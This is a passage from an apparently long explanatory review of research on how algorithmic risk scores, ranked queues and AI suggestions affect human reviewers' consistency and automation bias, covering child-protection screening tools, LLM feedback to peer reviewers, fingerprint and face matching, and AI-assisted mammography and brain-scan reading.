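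In Northampton, unlike Colorado, decisions moved towards the score, at least at the top of the scale. That would fit supervisors treating a very high score as a warning and paying little attention to other scores. The headline results don't show how often any one supervisor followed the tool, because Baron and colleagues group them by the children's risk and not by who made the decision. The same average could result if every supervisor became a little more willing to act on high scores, or if half of them changed a great deal and the others ignored the score. The first would leave the office about as consistent as before, while the second would make a family's outcome depend more on which supervisor handled the case.

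### When the score was wrong

Neither trial tested what staff do when the machine makes a mistake, but a software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to study this. For some time after the county introduced its screening tool, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so call screeners saw some scores that differed from what the model should have produced. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used 11,802 reports to compare the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores.

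Screeners considered more than the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, but only about 30% of the rest. Their extra suspicion seems to have been justified. Among the families investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

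The screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, so they were less protected against errors of commission than errors of omission. The tool labels a report a "mandatory screen-in" when the predicted risk of foster placement reaches 18 out of 20, and a screener then needs a supervisor's approval to close it. Screeners screened in 66% of reports with this label, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. At lower scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like families with correct ones.

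A third of the reports labelled "mandatory" were not investigated, which is strong evidence that staff don't simply do what the machine says. But the tool did influence them. Before it arrived, screeners sent 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the label for investigation. Afterwards they sent 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

It is harder to say how much the wrong labels misled them, because the researchers could not reproduce the faulty scores for the period before the launch. That leaves no rate without the tool to compare with the 57%. If the same screeners would have sent only 45% of those reports for investigation without it, the false labels caused many needless investigations, but if they would have sent 57% anyway, the labels did no harm.

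The figure is also an average across screeners, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not break it down by worker. If a third of the screeners obeyed every mandatory label and the others passed on 35% of the wrongly labelled reports, the average would still be about 57%. The staff as a whole would seem to be using their own judgment, even though a third of them had stopped checking the labels.

The circumstances favoured the screeners too. They could open the records the tool should have drawn on, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. A screener who reads the file has a fair chance of noticing the effects of a missing history, but would find it harder to notice that a model had read the history correctly and given it the wrong weight.

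### When the score hardly matters

A score can also fail to standardise decisions because staff don't pay enough attention to it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. Teams of a lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers met to discuss as many as four reports in an hour. Because of a technical limitation, they could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Nobody had chosen which families would get a score, so this created something like a natural trial.

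Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families, and more likely to choose the milder of two kinds of investigation. Decisions about high-risk cases changed little. The effects faded over time, even though teams seem to have consulted the score more often. The staff may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have looked at it out of habit and ignored it.

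A further test used the colours on the tool's display, which run from green to red. Families just below and just above a colour boundary have almost the same predicted risk, so a sudden jump in investigations there would mean that teams were reacting to the colour. Most boundaries showed no jump in the expected direction, but teams were more likely to investigate families just on the red side of the boundary between orange and red. This resembles the Northampton result, in which only the highest-risk children received noticeably different treatment.

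These estimates should be treated with caution. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same for both. Some of that gap may have existed before the launch, but the older records do not reliably show when meetings took place, so the tool's effect cannot be separated from any earlier difference. Haim and Vaithianathan present their method as a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts any earlier gap, yet they write in their limitations that unreliable timestamps made such an analysis impossible. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

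For many of the meetings, the study's data identify the supervisor who led them, a rare advantage for testing whether reviewers become more alike. The study concludes that such tools can reduce inconsistent screening decisions, but it reports no test of whether supervisors' decisions became more similar when they had the score. Its statistical models remove differences between supervisors to isolate the effect of the tool.

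The same models still give a rough idea of how much the supervisor matters. Adding the family's risk category to the model explained about 1.5% more of the variation in screening decisions, and adding the supervisor's identity explained about another 1.5%. Both figures are small, presumably because most decisions depend mainly on the allegation. Some of the supervisors' share is chance, since siblings in the same report usually share one decision, and some may reflect differences in the cases they handled. Still, which supervisor led the meeting may have mattered about as much as which of the five risk categories the family was in.

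Recordings from another Colorado county help explain why a score may have so little influence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which Douglas County teams discussed 207 reports. Some of the teams had access to a score and were told to discuss the case before looking at the score.

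The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their view and never questioned them. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it was based too heavily on a family's distant past or didn't account for the injury in the new report. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

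Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no statistically significant link. That test is weak, because its margin of error allows the odds of an investigation to be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The conversations are better evidence, though the caseworkers knew researchers were filming them and may have argued more carefully than usual. The researchers could not follow individual caseworkers from one meeting to the next, so they could not tell whether some deferred to the score more than others.

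A score that staff consult last, and mainly for reassurance, is unlikely to make their decisions more consistent. Two teams that had reached opposite decisions about a family could both see a score of 12, find it unhelpful, and keep their original decisions.

### AI feedback for peer reviewers

Scientific peer review is one of the few fields where organisers have measured disagreement directly. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report that the 2014 committees disagreed on about a quarter of all decisions. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly one paper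 in four and that Cohen's kappa was about a third, which counts as only "fair" agreement.

Thakkar and colleagues ran a large randomised experiment at a similar conference, ICLR 2025, to see whether AI could improve reviews. Their tool commented on the review and did not judge the paper. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a group of language models checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer, for instance, had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed out that the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Reviewers could ignore the advice, and the papers' authors never saw it.

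The researchers randomly selected half of the experiment's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Reviews in the selected half grew by an average of 21 words after submission, compared with 7 in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words.

Longer reviews are not always better, so two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues took these reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the tool's suggestions, whereas reviewers overall adopted about 18%. The comparison therefore shows that the advice mostly helped people who followed it, but not how much the average review improved.

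The main results are all averages or totals, and don't measure how much the quality of reviews varied before and after. The tool left 2,692 reviews alone because it found nothing in them to correct, so its help went to reviews with more room for improvement, which should narrow the gap in quality. But reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, and Thakkar and colleagues suspect that these were the more organised and engaged ones. If it is mainly careful reviewers who take the advice, the gap would widen.

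We can't tell from the average gain whether reviewers have become more alike. Suppose 100 weak reviews score 5 out of 10 for quality and 100 strong ones score 8. After feedback, reviewers revise 53 of the 200, about the rate at ICLR, and each revision adds one point. The average rises from 6.5 to about 6.8 whichever reviews are revised. But the gap between the two groups shrinks from 3 points to about 2.5 if all the revisions are to weak reviews, and grows to about 3.5 if they are all to strong ones.

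The experiment's design would allow a more direct test of whether reviewers became more alike. A third of the papers got no feedback on any of their reviews, and another third were due to get it on all of them. Each paper had about four reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10, so one could check whether the scores for each paper were closer together in the second group. The effect would probably be small, because the tool did not have access to the scores and average changes in scores were about the same with and without feedback.

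Reviewers of scientific papers also shouldn't necessarily be more alike, since an editor asks several people partly because each may notice something different. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that when two AI models reviewed the same paper, 21% of their points overlapped, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. If reviewers used the same few models to write their reviews, they might agree more but notice less as a group. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models to help draft their reviews.

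The ICLR tool largely avoids this problem because it helps reviewers express their own criticisms and does not suggest new ones. Giving an AI report to only one of a paper's two reviewers can also keep some variety. In child protection, variety between teams is less useful. A second opinion within a team may catch something, but a family does not benefit if a different team would have decided otherwise.

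### Why so few studies measure the differences

Good evidence from outside medicine shows that AI can narrow the gap between workers, but it comes from customer support rather than review. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support agents who received suggested replies from a language model. The newest and least skilled agents became much more productive, while the most experienced and skilled gained little. Productivity in support work is easy to measure by the number of customers' problems each agent resolves in an hour. There is no equivalent measure for hotline screeners, because a fast decision may be a bad one and the consequences may take years to appear.

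Of these child-protection studies, only Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) made consistency an explicit goal. This is the Allegheny evaluation that, according to MuckRock, found no noticeable effect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes its methods as quasi-experimental, including a comparison of trends before and after the launch. Without randomisation, other changes at the hotline could have hidden a modest effect.

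Researchers seldom study variation between reviewers, partly because they lack a yardstick and partly because estimating it takes many reviewers. They can draw on thousands of children to estimate the average effect on a child, but a county may have only a few dozen people who lead screening meetings.

Suppose that 60 supervisors each decide 100 reports with a score and 100 without, and investigate 42% on average. Even if they all had exactly the same standards, luck would spread their individual rates with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The observed spread combines this luck with the real differences between them:

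observed variance = real variance + variance due to chance

If the real standard deviation were 8 points without the score and 6 with it, supervisors would have become considerably more alike, but the observed standard deviation would fall only from about 9.4 points to 7.8. With 60 supervisors, each observed figure has a margin of error of around 1.5 points, so a study could easily miss the change. It would also be a problem if some supervisors regularly had harder cases than others, because their rates would then differ for good reasons.

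Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving every reviewer the same cases, as in the chest X-ray experiment. A county could do something similar with old reports, and a school with essays that teachers grade with and without a machine's suggestion. County staff may take less care over a report when no child's safety depends on it, but any disagreement would at least be about the same families.

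## What changes when the machine decides the order of review?

The caseworkers in Douglas County could dispute a risk score because they could see it on the screen. A ranked queue gives reviewers nothing as explicit to dispute. The software only sets the order, and a reviewer who works through the whole list still judges every item. Prioritisation can therefore look like the safest form of AI help, because it seems to leave the judgement to the reviewer.

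Reviewers usually know that the software scored the first item as most suspicious and has nearly cleared the last. A rank is therefore an implied verdict, and reviewers can defer to it much as they would to a stated one. Sorting also changes how common real problems are at each point in the queue. This could affect even reviewers who weren't told about the sorting, because they would eventually notice that they had stopped finding problems.

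The frequency of cancer can differ enormously between risk groups. In a Swedish breast screening trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, 4.7 per 1,000 with scores of 8 or 9, and 72.3 per 1,000 with a score of 10. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour would find three or four cancers an hour in the top group, but only about one every 100 hours in the lowest.

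### Why reviewers miss rare problems

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, cite laboratory work by Papesh and Goldinger on photo-ID checks, in which people were worse at detecting mismatched photos when only 10% were mismatched. Real problems are often much rarer. White and colleagues mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

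Boredom may play a part, but a perfectly attentive reviewer would show the effect too. Every item leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is, and the reviewer flags it if that impression exceeds a threshold. Suppose that impressions of harmless items average 0 and impressions of real problems average d, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a more skilled reviewer has a larger d. The threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is then

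threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where p is the share of items that are real problems and ln is the natural logarithm. As p falls, the threshold rises, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence before flagging anything.

Suppose that 145 of 10,000 items are real problems, that d is 2, and that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Software moves 1,000 items to the top of the queue, including 100 of the problems. The other 45 are among the 9,000 items below. The table compares a reviewer who sees the items in random order with an equally skilled one who knows which part of the queue each item comes from and uses the best threshold for each part.

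| | Random order | Ranked queue |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 100 problems at the top | 65 | 92 |
| Caught among the 45 problems lower down | 29 | 20 |
| All problems caught | 94 | 112 |
| False alarms | 527 | 388 |

With ranking, the reviewer catches more problems overall and raises fewer false alarms, so an organisation would be right to prefer it. But the reviewer catches only 44% of the problems in the lower part of the queue, down from 65%. The software failed to recognise these problems, so the reviewer was the only safeguard.

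A second reviewer working from the same ranked queue will have the same high threshold for the items at the bottom. Even if the two make their errors independently, 31% of the problems there will get past both of them, compared with 12% in random order. The calculation also assumes that reviewers examine every item with equal care. If they hurry through the bottom of the queue, d will fall too and they will miss still more.

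Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found this kind of threshold shift when people saw a stated verdict. They asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers also saw an earlier verdict, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human.

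The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. The effect was similar whichever source the volunteers believed the labels came from, although people said they trusted computers more. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but volunteers who saw labels were as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as those who did not.

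### Fingerprint examiners who did not know about the test

An item's position in a list is a weaker hint than a label, and the best-known test of its influence comes from forensic science. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) can search a database for similar prints and return a ranked list of candidates. A human examiner then compares each candidate with the print from the scene. Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a candidate's rank affects the examiner's conclusion in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

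Researchers sent marks to 23 working examiners as part of their routine casework, without telling them about the study. This makes the experiment unusually realistic, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. The experiment used 160 marks of medium or low quality, and the researchers knew the true match for each. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints.

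For each mark, some examiners received a list with the true match in first place. Others received lists with it in second, third, eighth, fifteenth or last place, or without it. This let Dror and Wertheim compare decisions about the same two prints at different ranks. The examiners had to call every candidate a match, a non-match or inconclusive, even if they had already found a match higher on the list. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200, of which 1,832 involved a true match.

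| Place of the true match in the list | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, counting both wrong exclusions and "inconclusive" verdicts. The miss rate varied between list positions by no more than chance could produce (p = 0.336). It did not rise steadily towards the bottom of the list, and was about the same in last place as in first. By a rough estimate, the true miss rate could still be about 7 percentage points higher when the match is anywhere but first.

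Examiners spent more time on the true match when it was ranked first, and they missed more matches in quicker comparisons. When Dror and Wertheim analysed rank and time together, they found that in fast comparisons examiners were more likely to miss a match ranked below first place, while rank made less difference in slower ones (p = 0.007 for the interaction).

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not control how long the examiners took. An examiner may dismiss a match quickly because the mark is smudged and the prints look unalike, so the difficulty of the pair could explain both the speed and the error. Dror and Wertheim warn that the link between time and errors is only a correlation, but in their conclusions they treat shorter times as a cause of missed matches. Their fitted curves also cross near the typical comparison time, so the model predicts slightly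 more misses in first place than in lower positions when examiners work slowly. That is hard to explain, which suggests that the model's details shouldn't carry much weight.

False identifications were far rarer than misses, but potentially more serious because they can implicate an innocent person. There were 49, or 0.09% of all comparisons, and they clustered in the first two places on the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had marked more than one candidate in the same list as a match. Examiners knew this was impossible, so they had probably clicked the wrong button. The other 12 also clustered near the top.

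One would expect wrong picks to cluster at the top of the list if examiners trusted the ranking, but also if they ignored it, because high-ranked candidates look more like the mark. The researchers moved only the true match, and the other candidates seem to have stayed in the software's order. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes picked a wrong candidate when the true match was further down the same list. But an examiner who fails to recognise a smudged true match can still be fooled by the best lookalike, wherever it appears. Without the probable clicking errors, there were no wrong picks above the true match in the 20-candidate lists and too few in the 10-candidate lists to establish a pattern.

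Two follow-up experiments with new prints gave mixed results. In the first, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers shuffled the candidates, and false identifications again clustered near the top of the list. In the second, neither shuffling nor the position of the true match had an overall effect on misses, and position no longer affected comparison times. Changing the spread of the software's similarity scores had no overall effect on misses in either experiment.

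Later summaries often overstate these results. For example, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) states that examiners more often declared a match with the print at the top of the list, whether or not it was the true match. But examiners recognised the true match 73.8% of the time when it was listed first and 71.4% of the time when it was lower down, which is not a reliable difference. The claim about wrong matches is based on between 12 and 49 decisions out of more than 53,000.

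The experiment may still understate what happens in real casework. About half of its lists contained a true match, whereas most real searches find none, so it hardly tested the prevalence effect. In casework, true matches also usually appear at the top of the list, but in the experiment they were as likely to be last as first. Examiners who noticed this over 160 lists would have had good reason to stop relying on the order.

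### Candidate lists of faces

Face recognition software produces similar lists, and passport offices use them to detect people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders and shows staff the most similar faces. White and colleagues reproduced this task with real Australian passport photos. Each list had eight faces from a database of more than a million, and half of the lists contained a true match. The researchers shuffled the faces, so reviewers saw the software's selection but not its ranking.

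The main comparison involved three groups:

| Group | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public, untrained | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff checked such lists every day and had some training, but they did no better than people who had never seen one. The specialists, who investigate suspected fraud, did about 20 points better than both groups. There were only seven specialists, so their true lead over the review staff could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 points. The specialists overlooked true matches about as often as everyone else, but were less likely to pick the wrong face.

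Individual passport officers scored between 20% and 85%, and years of service did not predict who did well. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, also found wide variation and no improvement with experience when officers worked without a list, comparing a photo with a live person or with one other photo.

A shared list therefore did not make reviewers equally good. The experiment had no condition without software, so we can't tell whether the list narrowed the gap between them. The list may even have made the task harder for everyone, because a search of a million photos turns up strangers who look very much alike.

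The result makes sense because the software reduced a million faces to eight and left the final comparison, where people differ most in skill, to the reviewer. In the worked example of deference, the novice caught up by copying the machine's verdict. A shuffled list gives reviewers no verdict to copy, though a ranking or a confidence score would.

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of confidence scores on 149 adults recruited online, who had no professional experience of the task. Each compared a photo of a robber with three faces that a face recognition program had supposedly selected. The confidence scores were always 98, 90 and 84, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the faces. Participants rated each face's likeness to the robber from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.2 to the face with the highest score, 3.6 to the next and 3.2 to the lowest.

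However, the scores did not affect whom participants accused. Of the 110 who chose one of the three faces, 34.5% chose the one with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the one with the lowest. All of them were wrong, because the robber was never among the candidates. In a separate task, participants did respond to a note about a candidate's past, and 51% of those who accused someone chose the person with previous convictions for similar crimes.

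It is also unclear whether the scores caused the difference in likeness ratings. The first face on the page always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84, so the order could explain some or all of the effect. The participants do not seem to have paid close attention either, since only 14% made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item memory check. At most, the experiment shows that a random number can change how similar two faces seem to a casual observer.

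### Prioritisation that decides how much review an item gets

In the fingerprint experiment, examiners had to judge every candidate, whatever its rank. Rank matters more when items at the bottom get less review than those at the top, or none at all, as can happen in content moderation queues. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,915 women, tested a policy of giving lower-ranked scans less review.

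European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, a random half of the women got this double reading without AI. For the other half, the number of radiologists depended on the software's risk score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

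The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks around suspicious spots, but only after a first look without them. Lång and colleagues explain that they wanted to exploit the bias the scores would introduce. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms in a group where they know cancer is rare, and miss fewer cancers where they know it is common. The worked example of the ranked queue shows the same shift in threshold.

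*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the results after two years of follow-up.

| | AI decides one or two readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
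| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The best available check on errors of omission is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. That rate was 12% lower with AI. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so even its upper end was within the 20% increase that the trial had set as its limit.

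This is strong evidence that a well-designed priority rule can save a lot of work without causing more missed cancers overall. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the evidence comes from one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening.

The overall rate can't show whether women with low scores did as well as they would have with two readers, because gains among women with high scores can hide losses in the low-score group. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, but that count excludes any cancers they missed. If a low score makes radiologists less suspicious, they will find fewer cancers in that group, and the low scores will look more accurate than they are.

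Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score of 10, but only 45% of the interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers in those studies would have had only one reader. A second reader would not have caught all of them, since only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

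The radiologists evidently still used their own judgment when the software flagged a woman as extra high risk. They were told to recall all the women in this group except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9%. Among the first 80,000 women, 72% of those recalled from this group had cancer.

### Why MASAI does not show whether readers became more alike

Like the child-protection trials, MASAI reports averages, which do not show how individual radiologists performed. The software also gave a second reading to the women with the highest scores, so the programme could have found more cancers even if no radiologist read any better than before.

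The design also makes agreement between readers hard to measure. About 92% of the examinations in the AI group had only one reader, so there is no second assessment to compare with the first. Where there were two readers, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is standard in that region, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they would have reached the same conclusion independently.

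The trial also did not test whether novices catch up with experienced readers. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Only one had less than two years, and under the trial's rules that radiologist could not read alone. Simulation studies of AI in breast screening have a similar gap. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* notes that earlier studies, in which AI replaced one of the two readers, did not separate their results by the readers' experience or accuracy.

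The trial's records might settle part of the question. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so the same people worked with and without AI. A typical radiologist did thousands of readings, so researchers could check whether the radiologists' recall rates were closer together when they had the AI's scores.

A priority rule could also make a woman's result depend more on who reads her mammogram. Suppose some radiologists catch 60% of subtle cancers and others catch 90%. With a single reader, a woman's chance of detection is either 60% or 90%. With two independent readers, either of whom can recall her, it ranges from 84% if both are weaker readers to 99% if both are stronger ones. The second reading cuts the difference from 30 percentage points to 15, though by less in practice if the first reader influences the second. In MASAI, most women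 in the AI group had only one reader, so their results would vary more from reader to reader unless the AI's scores and marks had made the radiologists' detection rates more similar.

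## How often do reviewers accept a wrong machine verdict, and does experience protect them?

Screening trials such as MASAI reveal little about what radiologists do when the software is wrong about a particular woman, because such cases are rare and often discovered only later. To study them, researchers usually have to plant wrong verdicts among correct ones and count how often reviewers accept the wrong ones.

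### Mammograms with false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

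When the AI suggested the correct category, inexperienced radiologists chose it for 79.7% of mammograms and very experienced ones for 82.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the correct category for 19.8% and 45.5%, respectively. The lead author told the radiological society RSNA it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*).

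The two groups performed almost equally well when the software's suggestions were right. If a hospital's software were right 95% of the time and its staff behaved like these radiologists, the overall gap between the groups would be only about 4 points, but it would be 26 points on the mammograms where the software was wrong.

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 11 inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of 5 months, the 11 moderately experienced ones for 13 months, and the 5 very experienced ones for nearly 11 years. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years for the same groups, presumably for radiology as a whole. The moderately experienced group was therefore also fairly new to mammograms, and the findings about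 very experienced radiologists depend on five people.

### What the missing baseline hides

The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that none of the radiologists read mammograms without suggestions, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't measure how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. Some of the 79.7% is due to correct suggestions, which radiologists could simply copy. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got only 25% of those 12 right on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

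The deference model from the first worked example gives a rough idea of the damage. As before, a is unaided accuracy and r is the deference rate, here assumed to be the same for all 40 mammograms:

accuracy with a correct suggestion = r + (1 − r) × a

accuracy with a wrong suggestion = (1 − r) × a

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves r, so the difference between the two accuracies is the deference rate. Either equation then gives the unaided accuracy.

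| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with a correct suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct with a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Implied deference rate | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Implied unaided accuracy | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Implied gain from a correct suggestion, in points | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Implied loss from a wrong suggestion, in points | 30 | 32 | 26 |

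On these assumptions, the veterans copied the suggestions much less often than the newcomers but lost almost as many correct answers when the suggestions were wrong, because they had more correct answers to lose. The veterans would then have done better on the machine's mistakes mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

The estimate would change if the 12 mammograms were unusually hard, or if the radiologists could partly tell good suggestions from bad ones. Finding out would require having radiologists read the same images without the AI's suggestions.

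### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) includes that baseline. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. The software marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on almost half of them. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It correctly marked 26 cancers and left 6 healthy women's images unmarked.

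On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% aided, or from ten cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. That is the smallest value the statistical test can produce with ten readers, and it implies that all ten found fewer cancers with the software and that experience did not fully protect any of them.

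On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. In one normal mammogram, for example, the software marked three regions and gave them scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so with the software. Low scores may have reassured them.

When the software wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, readers using it would have recalled about 60% of the women (a specificity of 39%). Without it, they had recalled nearly 80%, so people also found these images suspicious on their own, and the software's marks did not make matters worse. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that the readers handled false alarms well, which is generous given how many healthy women they would still have recalled.

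When the software raises a false alarm, it marks a particular spot, which an experienced reader can examine and dismiss in a few seconds. If it misses a cancer, the reader has to search the whole image, as they would without the software, but with the impression that the software has already checked it and found nothing.

Eye-tracking cameras showed slightly less searching on the missed cancers, where readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one area) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. Fixations also became shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues report this for the false alarms in their abstract, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

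These changes seem too small to explain the drop in cancers detected. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for images without marks, the number of fixations would have fallen by less than one. The readers may have looked at some of the missed cancers and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them. In that case, they would have needed stronger evidence before recalling the woman, even though they searched almost as carefully.

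### The problem with a fixed reading order

All ten readers worked alone first and with the software second, a weakness this experiment shares with the before-and-after study of generalists' mammograms. The readers had already seen the images, for instance, and may have approached the second round differently.

This matters because both main results show fewer recalls in the second round, one among women with missed cancers and the other among women with false alarms. A general shift towards recalling fewer women would produce this pattern without any automation bias.

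The threshold model from the ranked queue suggests that such a shift does not easily explain the whole drop in sensitivity. The readers' threshold for recall rose by about 0.53 standard deviations on the false alarms. The same rise would have cut sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, but sensitivity fell to 39%. That would leave about 12 of the 32 lost points to be explained by the software's failure to mark the cancers. This estimate is rough, because the software may itself have caused some or all of the shift on the false alarms by showing low scores.

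The sample was also small, with ten readers, one product and few healthy images that the software had cleared. Hall notes that the readers knew mammography well but had little experience with AI. With practice, they might have learned where the software tends to fail, or come to trust it more.

### False alarms on brain scans

A German experiment avoided the fixed order and compared readers with different levels of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, in 20 scans. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used AI software for half of the scans and worked alone on the rest. Ten scans had at least one false alarm from the software, and the researchers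 told readers to look at its marks before the original images.

The three inexperienced readers were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology. They rated 63.3% of the falsely marked arteries as certainly free of an aneurysm when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the marks. For three moderately experienced radiologists, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which could be due to chance. For three specialist neuroradiologists, it was 63.3% with and without the marks.

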